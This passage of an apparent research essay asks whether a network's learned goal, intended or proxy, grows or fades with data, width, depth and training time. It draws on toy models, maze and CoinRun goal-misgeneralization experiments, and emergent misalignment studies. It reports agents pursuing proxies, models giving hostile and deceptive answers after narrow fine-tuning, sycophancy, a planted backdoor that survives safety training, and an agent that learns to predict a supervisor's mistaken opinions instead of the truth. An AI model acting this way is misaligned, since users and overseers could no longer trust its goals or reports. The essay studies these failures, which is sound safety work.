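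A random walk shows the conflict, because its average drift is easy to estimate afterwards but hard to use for a forecast. Suppose a particle takes 10,000 steps, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a small average drift. The start and end points alone are enough to estimate the drift to within about 0.01, and recording every step would not improve the estimate. But a forecast that uses a drift known only to within 0.05 can miss the end point by 500, five times its random spread of 100.

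Raju, Machta and Sethna (2017), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, use the Fisher information to make the first half of this precise. Keeping only every b-th position of the particle reduces the information about the n-th cumulant of a step by a factor of b^(n−1), at least near a Gaussian. For b = 100, the estimate of the drift is as good as before, but the error in the variance is ten times larger and the error in the third cumulant is 100 times larger. Raju and colleagues find the same pattern in magnets, where coarse observations preserve information about relevant couplings but lose it about irrelevant ones.

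The observer's ranking need not exactly match the ranking by growth rates. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) counts the diffusion constant, which sets the variance of the walk, as relevant because it remains comparatively easy to measure at large scales. The variance is marginal, however, when classified by its growth rate.

If g is relevant, an auditor has a good chance of recovering a network's goal from its large-scale behaviour, but a developer predicting that goal from an early measurement of g needs very high precision. If g is irrelevant, networks with different initial values of g end up with the same goal, so the developer can predict it without measuring g. This is reassuring only if the shared goal is acceptable, which it isn't if every mouse ends up heading for the corner.

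### A toy model with one distinguishing feature

In a toy model, meant only as an illustration, a linear learner scores outcomes by adding up weighted features. The intended goal and the proxy give the same weight to every feature except d, which has weight 1 under the intended goal and −1 under the proxy. The learner's weight on d is therefore g. Feature d is +1 or −1 on a fraction ε of the training examples, zero on the rest, and uncorrelated with the other features.

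Before training, g has mean 0 and variance 1, and κ = 1. The average of d² is ε, so this feature has eigenvalue ε. The formula for the learned share of a mode, which *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) also derives for kernel regression in general, then gives

learned share = εP/(εP + 1).

| Examples P | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
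| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0 |

The product εP is the expected number of examples that distinguish the goals. One such example gives a share of one half, and 99 give 99%. With ε = 0.001 and P = 1,000, the expected number is one, but about 37% of datasets contain no distinguishing example, and a learner trained on one of them learns nothing about g.

If ε = 0, no amount of data helps. The starting assumption, or prior, then determines g, and half of the learners drawn from it favour the proxy. In a real network, the architecture, initial weights and training method would all contribute to this prior.

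For positive ε, the ratio of the learned share to the unlearned share is εP. Ten times as much data multiplies this ratio by ten, so the signal in the data grows relative to the prior. Coarse-graining by discarding examples shrinks the signal, which is therefore irrelevant on that axis by the strict definition. But in the flow of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, which removes modes and rescales the rest, the amount of data is relevant. Which goal the learner ends up with depends on how large εP is when the process stops, so neither label determines it.

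The signal can also favor the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, and could learn either to report the truth or to predict the engineer's opinion. If the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, some examples distinguish the two goals but reward the wrong one, and every sufficiently capable agent learns to predict the engineer's opinion. In the toy model, more data then pushes g towards −1. If the engineer makes mistakes only on code outside the training set, ε is zero, and the agent can learn either goal.

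Developers can sometimes raise ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which an adversary selects the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, so an agent that ignores the cheese encounters many mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In the toy model, raising ε from 0.001 to 0.5 with 1,000 examples increases the learned share from 0.5 to 0.998. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to optimal under their procedure also stays close to optimal for the intended goal in deployment, provided the adversary can generate the distinguishing mazes and the reward is correct in them. In this setting, ε is a control parameter because it determines whether the learner can forget its initial goal.

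### The signal and the initial weight during training

Training time gives a similar result. If the learner starts at g = g₀ and has unlimited data, gradient flow gives

g(t) = (1 − e^(−ηεt)) + g₀ e^(−ηεt).

The first term is the signal from the data, and the second is what remains of the initial weight. The table uses η = 0.1.

| Steps | Signal, ε = 0.001 | Initial weight left, ε = 0.001 | Signal, ε = 0 | Initial weight left, ε = 0 |
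|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0 | 1 |

Training takes about 6,900 steps to erase half of the initial weight on d, compared with seven steps for a feature that is +1 or −1 in every example. A learner can therefore master its task long before training corrects its goal.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) derives the same decay for linear networks trained on a finite dataset. The weights never change from their initial values along directions with a zero eigenvalue, which the paper calls the frozen subspace. The eigenvalue is computed from the training examples, so g can be frozen even when ε is positive if the dataset contains no distinguishing example.

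Their solution also includes noise in the labels, which matters when there are few distinguishing examples. Long training replaces the initial weight with the best fit to those examples, including their noise, so it can completely erase the initial goal and still produce the wrong one. With a noise variance of 1 and one distinguishing example, g ends at 1 plus or minus 1 and has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. With 100 such examples, the typical error is 0.1.

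Training methods that shrink the weights can remove even a frozen initial weight, as *Minnorm training* (2018) shows for linear networks. In the toy model, adding weight decay of strength δ brings g to ε/(ε + δ) after long training, whatever its starting value. If ε is zero, g ends at zero, so the learner loses its initial goal without gaining another, and something else has to break the tie in deployment.

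### What width and depth change

Even a very wide network can keep part of its initial goal after training. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies networks wide enough for the kernel to stay constant. Training finds the function closest to the network's initial output among those that fit the data. The part of the initial output that remains is the part the network could not have reconstructed from that output's values at the training inputs. This part can be large if the inputs that distinguish two goals are unlike anything in the training data.

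A random initial lean towards one goal scales with width as the random initial output does, so it is roughly marginal under standard scaling and irrelevant under 1/N scaling, where its exponent is −1/2. Zhang and colleagues also propose an initialization that sets the initial output to zero without changing the kernel, which removes the random lean at any width. Their theory covers regression but not cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, because cross-entropy reaches its minimum only at infinitely large weights.

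Removing the random lean still leaves the systematic effects of architecture and initialization. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) compares networks that all reach zero training error from initial weights of different sizes. Only those with small initial weights generalized to input–output routes absent from the training data. This generalization broke down with large initial weights, which put the networks in the constant-kernel regime. The result shows that the training regime can determine behaviour that the training data do not, although the experiment did not involve goals.

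Depth can delay the correction of a goal. If the weight on d is a product of two equal weights in successive layers, the equation from the deep linear network gives

dg/dt = 2ηεg(1 − g).

With η = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and a starting value of 0.001, g reaches only 0.05 after 20,000 steps in the two-layer learner, compared with 0.86 in the single-layer learner. The two-layer learner gets halfway after about 34,500 steps, or later if it starts closer to zero. The starting value therefore determines when training corrects the goal but does not affect the final result. As before, growth during training does not make g relevant in the strict sense.

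If layer depth is the axis, the question is instead whether two inputs that differ only in d become more or less distinguishable from layer to layer in a trained network. One cannot answer this with the toy model. In a random network, the growth factor χ applies to every small difference between inputs. A trained network could preserve some differences and suppress others, so one would have to measure the growth of differences in d separately.

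### A distant observable for deployment

The verdict on g also depends on the observable. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, give a definition of relevance that makes this choice explicit. They divide a physical system into a block V, a surrounding buffer, and everything beyond the buffer, E. They then compress V into a smaller variable H that minimizes

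I(V; H) − γ I(H; E).

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes detail, and the second rewards information about the distant part of the system. The buffer excludes short-range correlations, and γ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If γ is small, the best compression keeps no information about the block. As γ increases, H captures additional features of the block one by one.

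Gordon and colleagues prove that, for a large buffer and strong compression, H depends on the block only through the most relevant variable under renormalization. In the two-dimensional Ising model, this is the magnetisation. For a buffer as long as the system's circumference, their formula gives a squared correlation of about 0.21 for the magnetisation and about 0.0000035 for the next most relevant variable, the energy. A numerical calculation on a small Ising lattice closely matched the predicted threshold for γ.

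We could apply this definition to objectives by letting V be a network's weights or activations and E the network's behaviour in deployment. The buffer would exclude situations so similar to training that both goals lead to the same action.

In the toy model, the choice of E makes a large difference. Suppose that g has variance 1 across networks, and that the rest of the score also has variance 1. On an input with d = 1, the score carries half a bit of information about g. On a random training input, with ε = 0.001, it carries 0.0005 bits on average. A compression chosen to predict training behaviour would probably drop g, while one chosen to predict deployment behaviour could keep it.

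The definition requires the joint distribution of V and E, and nobody has samples of deployment behaviour before deployment. Constructed test situations can substitute for deployment, but only if the designers think of situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour. Mutual information also depends on variation, so if every network in the sample pursues the proxy and deployment behaviour doesn't vary, no internal variable carries information about it. A goal that all the networks shared would therefore count as irrelevant, however harmful it was. The proof of equivalence covers physical systems with short-range interactions, and no comparable result exists for neural networks.

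### Features that fade but still matter

In the toy model, coarse-graining can also discard a feature that matters for safety. Removing d from the description changes the average squared score on the training data by at most 0.001 when g lies between −1 and 1. In a deployment where every input has d = ±1, the change can be as large as 1. Someone who checks the simplified description only against training performance would accept it, although it omits the difference between the goals.

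Greenspan and colleagues list dangerously irrelevant features among the ways a renormalization scheme for networks could fail. They want guarantees that changing only the discarded part of a network cannot shift a chosen observable by more than a stated amount. A bound on the training average is not enough for rare but serious behaviour, because a large effect on a few inputs can leave the average almost unchanged.

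In the example above, the main problem is the choice of observable. The strict form of danger, where a coupling that tends to zero has a different effect from one that is exactly zero, can also occur. Suppose an agent chooses between two outcomes that match on every feature except d. If it always picks the higher score, only the sign of g matters, so it makes the same choice at g = 0.001 as at g = 1, but at g = 0 the scores tie. This resembles the quartic coupling in the five-dimensional magnet. The danger disappears if the agent's choices are random enough. For example, an agent that picks the d = +1 outcome with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20g)) does so almost always at g = 1 but only 50.5% of the time at g = 0.001.

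*Renormalization Group Approach to Interacting Fermions* points out that an irrelevant coupling can also matter, because before it fades it can change the relevant couplings, which then grow on their own. A counterpart in training might be an agent that briefly pursues a proxy goal. The agent's actions affect which experiences it learns from, so the proxy could still influence its final goal after the agent has abandoned the proxy.

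This all assumes that the network has a feature like d. The early roadmap for Greenspan and colleagues' agenda left open whether abstract notions such as deception arise naturally among a network's own variables, and whether renormalization could detect them reliably. Friedl and colleagues set aside a similar problem by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, a developer may ask about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

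A distinction that is simple for people can also be complicated for a network. In the earlier example with eight spins, the network needed about 16 million examples to learn half of the root, the product of all the visible spins. If the difference between two goals is a product like this, a network may fail to learn it even when every training example distinguishes the two goals.

Even so, an objective can be a useful variable without corresponding to any single feature or set of weights. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression. In one, a coarse summary of a system's states predicts what it will do next. In the other, behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the parameters, so systems with very different parameters can behave alike. "Heads for the cheese" could be a good summary of the first kind for many networks whose weights have little in common.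 In that case, researchers would have to measure g from the networks' choices in situations that distinguish the goals, and track it along the scale axis.

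## Do experiments show objectives growing or fading along any axis?

No published study appears to have measured a scaling exponent for a learned objective along depth, width, training time or data. The evidence is indirect and comes from several experiments that vary one of these quantities and record how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data.

The closest published exponents come from *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which models the effort needed to correct a behaviour as a power of model size. In public data on classifiers from the Pythia family, the computation needed to bring the success rate of adversarial attacks below 10% grew as size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for self-reported risky dispositions. For sycophancy, the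 tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, but the result was inconclusive.

These exponents measure how the amount of correction needed grows with model size, and that amount can change while the disposition stays the same. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Between 128 and 256 training examples removed it when the trigger was known, but at four of five model sizes it survived safety training that did not use the trigger. Also, an exponent below 1 is good news only if the budget for corrections grows in proportion to model size. If the budget grows at a different rate, the threshold changes.

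*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies something closer to goals. It trains transformers to imitate an optimizer that descends a quadratic function, then has them continue from their own outputs. As model size increased, the systematic part of the error fell much faster than the random part. But every training example came from an optimizer with the same goal, so the experiment measures how accurately models pursue that goal. It doesn't test which of two goals they would learn from ambiguous data.

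### Coins, cheese and the share of distinguishing levels

The agent in the previous section that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin was playing CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues first trained it in levels where the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

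They then trained several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a larger share of the training levels. A 2% share greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped further. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately, so that an agent that played badly would not be mistaken for one with the wrong goal.

An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, trained an agent without distinguishing levels and found that it still collected 59.13% of the coins in 50,000 test levels. That was only 3.63 percentage points more than a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random, and the surplus may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Any estimate of g from this game must therefore subtract the accidental rate.

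*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to follow the coin anywhere. However, Langosco and colleagues found that agents in a maze kept using location as a proxy until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

These early studies did not test positive shares below 2%. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three kinds of maze. Within each kind, they kept the network, the training length and the distribution of test mazes the same. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behaviour.

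| Task | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin | end of level | 2% or less |
| Cheese in the corner | cheese | top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese | dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

The tenfold difference between the two cheese mazes suggests that the share alone does not determine the outcome. How readily the network learns each proxy probably matters too. Network capacity is not the limit in the corner maze, because the same network learned to reach the cheese at a share of 1% when an adversary replayed the levels where it did worst.

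The share of distinguishing levels is the toy model's control parameter, ε. Testing the data axis requires keeping that share fixed and adding levels. If only the total number of distinguishing levels matters, doubling the number of levels should halve the share needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that training for substantially longer slightly improved the results in the dish maze. This effect is in the expected direction but looks weaker than halving.

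The proof about the corner-seeking mouse offers a rival explanation, that training's tolerance for imperfect policies may set the threshold. If so, adding more levels of the same kind does not move it. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They also cannot separate the effect of data from that of training time, because ordinary training keeps generating new levels, so longer training also means more data.

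### Which grammatical rule does a model learn?

Language offers a cleaner test because researchers can choose training examples for which two rules give the same result. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause, as English requires. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule moves "doesn't" instead of "does".

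The training questions never distinguished the rules, but the models also had to copy ordinary statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 training runs failed to learn the English rule. When every statement had such a clause, the runs strongly favoured that rule. Every model scored 100% on questions of the kind it had trained on.

This complicates the idea of counting distinguishing examples. The question task had none, so ε was zero by that count, yet a second task, copying, decided which rule the models applied to new questions. Qin and colleagues suggest that a tree structure is a more efficient way to predict sentences with embedded clauses, and a model that has learned this structure for copying can reuse it for questions. If so, the copying task changes which rule is easier to learn, and no small initial preference has to grow.

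The number of examples was also a poor summary of the data. Qin and colleagues trained models on 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, all with embedded clauses, and changed only the number of distinct sentence structures among the statements. With fewer than five structures, the models memorized the ones they had seen. Between five and 20, their accuracy on questions that distinguish between the possible rules swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the English rule. P was the same in all three cases, so anyone reporting an exponent for data would have to specify whether new examples bring new structures.

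A related task gave a similar result. The models had to put a verb into the present tense, and could make it agree with either the subject or the nearest noun. When 5% of the sentences had embedded clauses, most runs did worse than chance on one type of sentence that distinguishes the two rules. As the share rose to 50%, most runs learned to use the subject. Qin and colleagues again kept the total number of sentences fixed. They caution that results from such small synthetic languages may not carry over to larger models.

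### Differences between random seeds

If small differences in g grow, training runs that start almost alike could end with different goals. Changing the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as initial weights and the order of examples, is an easy way to create such differences.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On the standard test, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

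Details that barely affected the standard test therefore had a large effect elsewhere, though five of the six main categories of test sentence gave reasonably consistent results. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in any of many equally attractive minima. Later work by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues supports this. They found that copies that used syntax and copies that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts.

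All 100 copies were the same size, so the experiment measures the spread between copies but not how that spread changes with size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compares two sizes, with 1,000 fine-tuning runs each. The standard deviation of test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. However, this was an ordinary test, and the paper attributes the difference to unstable fine-tuning, which can occur even if the networks have the same objectives.

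The best evidence about behaviour on new kinds of input comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues' *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained each model on the question task with 80 random seeds, with embedded clauses in 90% of the copied statements, and changed only the number of layers. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on questions that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the other rule.

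Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because three-layer models lack the capacity to apply either rule consistently. That explanation is simpler than a small difference growing with total depth L, which the pattern resembles. If they are right, there was no settled preference at three layers that could have grown by six.

Their other experiments show the spread shrinking. They took two Qwen2.5 models, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and retrained them on text that included 10% multiple-choice questions. The runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which failed even to answer in the right format. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or above. Raising the share of multiple-choice questions had a similar effect in the smaller model. At 5% most runs failed, at 10% they split, and above 20% none failed.

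If a fraction p of runs scores 100% and the rest score 0%, the standard deviation across runs is 100√(p(1 − p)) percentage points, which is 30 at p = 0.1, 50 at p = 0.5 and 30 again at p = 0.9. A researcher could therefore report that the spread grows among small models and shrinks among large ones, even if p rises steadily with model size. Zhao and colleagues also found the two groups of runs in the continuous loss, so the groups are not just an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

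Width and depth can also have opposite effects in the same task. Zhao and colleagues found a range in which extra width lowered average accuracy, while extra depth raised it, when models had to count further than in training. In an addition task, one-layer models of every tested width failed on longer numbers, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths used in training. Counting and addition are skills, so these results provide little direct evidence about objectives, but an exponent measured along one axis clearly cannot be used for the other.

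### Broad changes during narrow fine-tuning

For training time, the most relevant recent experiments are on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models for the same effect, saving checkpoints during training. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, using 5,400 examples and about 40 steps. Another language model scored 720 answers from each model for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect is the difference between the insecure and secure versions, which removes changes that any fine-tuning on code would cause.

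Only two of the 12 models showed a significant drop in alignment with both random seeds. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of those two models, had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 with almost no change in alignment, and its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint without a significant effect. When the training data were reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after an average of 38.6% of the progress. The timing therefore depends on how close the training topic is to the test questions.

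Steady growth can look like a sudden jump, as it does in the deep linear network, so a late onset does not establish a growth rate. Suppose an alignment difference starts at 0.02 points and doubles every five steps. It is 0.06 points at step 8, 0.32 at step 20 and 5.1 at step 40. With about eight checkpoints per run, this growth would be hard to distinguish from a sudden switch. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which models learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. That favours a fast transition, although steady growth followed by saturation also has a steep section.

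The starting model may matter more than anything that grows during fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, with a correlation of −0.60. They interpret this as erosion of something already present, but acknowledge that the better-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

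It is also unclear whether one number can describe the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate hides what kind of misalignment a model has. A raw rate on a fine-tuned model also combines behaviour that was present before fine-tuning, effects close to the training topic and broad effects. The paper instead measures shifts in eight kinds of behaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a benign one. It says the reason for the broad generalization is disputed. The model may have acquired a new goal, or it may be imitating a type of character or writing style from its pretraining data.

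Results on model size are suggestive at best. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect of insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. Models above 200 billion parameters drive the first correlation. The models also came from different families, so width, depth and pretraining data changed together, and the learning rate varied by model. Three additional open models showed a significant effect with only one of the two seeds. Among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Thomas Dickson and colleagues found the opposite trend, but it was not statistically significant.

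### Does a direction get stronger from layer to layer?

Emergent misalignment also suggests tracking a direction in a model's internal vectors that separates aligned from misaligned answers along depth. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites evidence that models misaligned by different kinds of training represent misalignment in similar ways. If the same direction can be followed through the layers, one could test whether the signal along it grows.

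*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests whether such a direction survives fine-tuning. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but a partial recovery cannot rule out a substantial rotation, because a direction rotated by 60 degrees still has half its length along the old one. On a separate honesty test, steering raised the score to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above the original model's 56.3%, so it did more than reverse the effect of fine-tuning.

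None of these results measures how the signal changes from one layer to the next. Even a measured increase could be ambiguous, because the internal vector in a residual network may get longer with depth. Suppose the component along the misalignment direction grows from 1 to 4 while the length of the whole vector grows from 10 to 80. The raw signal has quadrupled, but its size relative to the vector has fallen from 10% to 5%. Without an agreed rescaling, one could reasonably describe the signal as either growing or fading.

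A direction can also become easier to read without getting stronger. Researchers often look for a feature by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's internal vectors as input. The probe's accuracy improves if unrelated variation along the direction shrinks, even when the signal stays the same. The objective is therefore not necessarily growing at the layer where the probe is most accurate.

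Reading an agent's objective from only one place can be misleading, as an experiment in CoinRun shows. The agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running to the right and passed through. The critic's values suggest an objective of reaching the wall, but the agent's behaviour shows a tendency to move right.

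Intervening on the network avoids some of these problems. One could push an early layer's vector slightly along the direction, follow the effect to the output, and compare it with the effect of a random push of the same length. If the push along the direction grows relative to the random one and changes the model's choices, that is evidence of growth inside the network. One could also join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* combines fine-tuned BERTs this way to locate failures to generalize. This method could help find the layers where two strategies separate, but would not give a growth rate by itself.

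### A measurement that would count

The maze experiments already contain most of what is needed. What is missing is a small, controlled change in the goal-distinguishing signal, repeated at several points along each axis. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose a width, depth, number of training steps and number of mazes. In a small share ε of the mazes, put the cheese away from the corner.
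2. Train pairs of agents that have the same random seed but slightly different shares, such as 1% and 1.1%.
3. Test both agents in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Record how often each reaches the cheese, and subtract the rate at which an agent that cannot see the cheese would find it by accident. The difference between the two agents, averaged over seeds, is Δ.
4. Double one of the four quantities, keep the others fixed, and measure Δ again.
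5. Calculate the exponent y = log₂(Δ after doubling / Δ before doubling), and repeat for at least three doublings.

The toy model shows why one doubling is not enough. If the agent's success rate followed the learned share εP/(εP + 1), raising ε from 0.001 to 0.0011 would increase that rate by an amount that depends on P.

| Examples P | Success rate at ε = 0.001 | Δ | Approximate exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
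| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0082 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.0238 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.0076 | −0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.0009 | −0.98 |

The same signal seems to grow, then stay constant, then fade. Only the first rows measure a growth rate near the fixed point, which here is a learner that has not yet picked up the signal. The later decline is saturation, since an agent that almost always reaches the cheese has little room to improve. The fit should therefore use settings where success is still uncommon. Halving the change in ε should halve Δ, and if it does not, the change in ε is too large.

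Measuring small changes takes many runs. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 1,000 independent pairs, the error in Δ is about 13%. An exponent estimated from one doubling then has an error of 0.27, which falls to 0.09 if the estimate compares the first and last settings across three doublings. If the success rates of agents that share a seed have a correlation of 0.8, 200 pairs give the same precision. Three doublings on each of four axes, plus the shared starting point, make 13 settings, or 5,200 runs with 200 pairs at each. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each size in their addition task, and each run took at most six hours on one GPU. At six hours per run, the whole experiment would take about 31,000 GPU-hours.

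The experiments should vary one axis at a time. For data, two versions should each double the total number of mazes. One should keep ε fixed, so that the number of distinguishing mazes also doubles, and the other should keep that number fixed, so that ε halves. If a signal grows only in the first version, it depends on the number of distinguishing mazes, not on data in general. For training time, the agent should revisit a fixed set of mazes, because new mazes would add data as well. For width, the experiment should cover both scaling rules for the output. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that even the exponents of ordinary scaling laws can depend on whether a network learns features and on how the data are prepared. Doubling the number of layers tests depth across models, and the layer-by-layer push described above tests it within one model.

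The experiment also needs a control for general sensitivity. A second set of pairs could differ in an equally rare feature unrelated to the goal, such as the shape of a wall. If behaviour becomes equally sensitive to this feature, the growth is not specific to the objective. Testing the agents on mazes with the cheese in the corner would show whether they can still navigate.

Extrapolating to larger models would remain risky even with a good fit. Canale proves that when several power laws with positive weights add up, the exponent of the total rises with size. For example, two contributions that start out equal and grow with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2 have a combined exponent of 0.85 at first and 1.17 after a hundredfold increase in size, when the faster one dominates. A fit to small models would underestimate the growth in large ones. If Δ is a sum of this kind, the exponents from successive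 doublings should rise, which is another reason to report each one separately.
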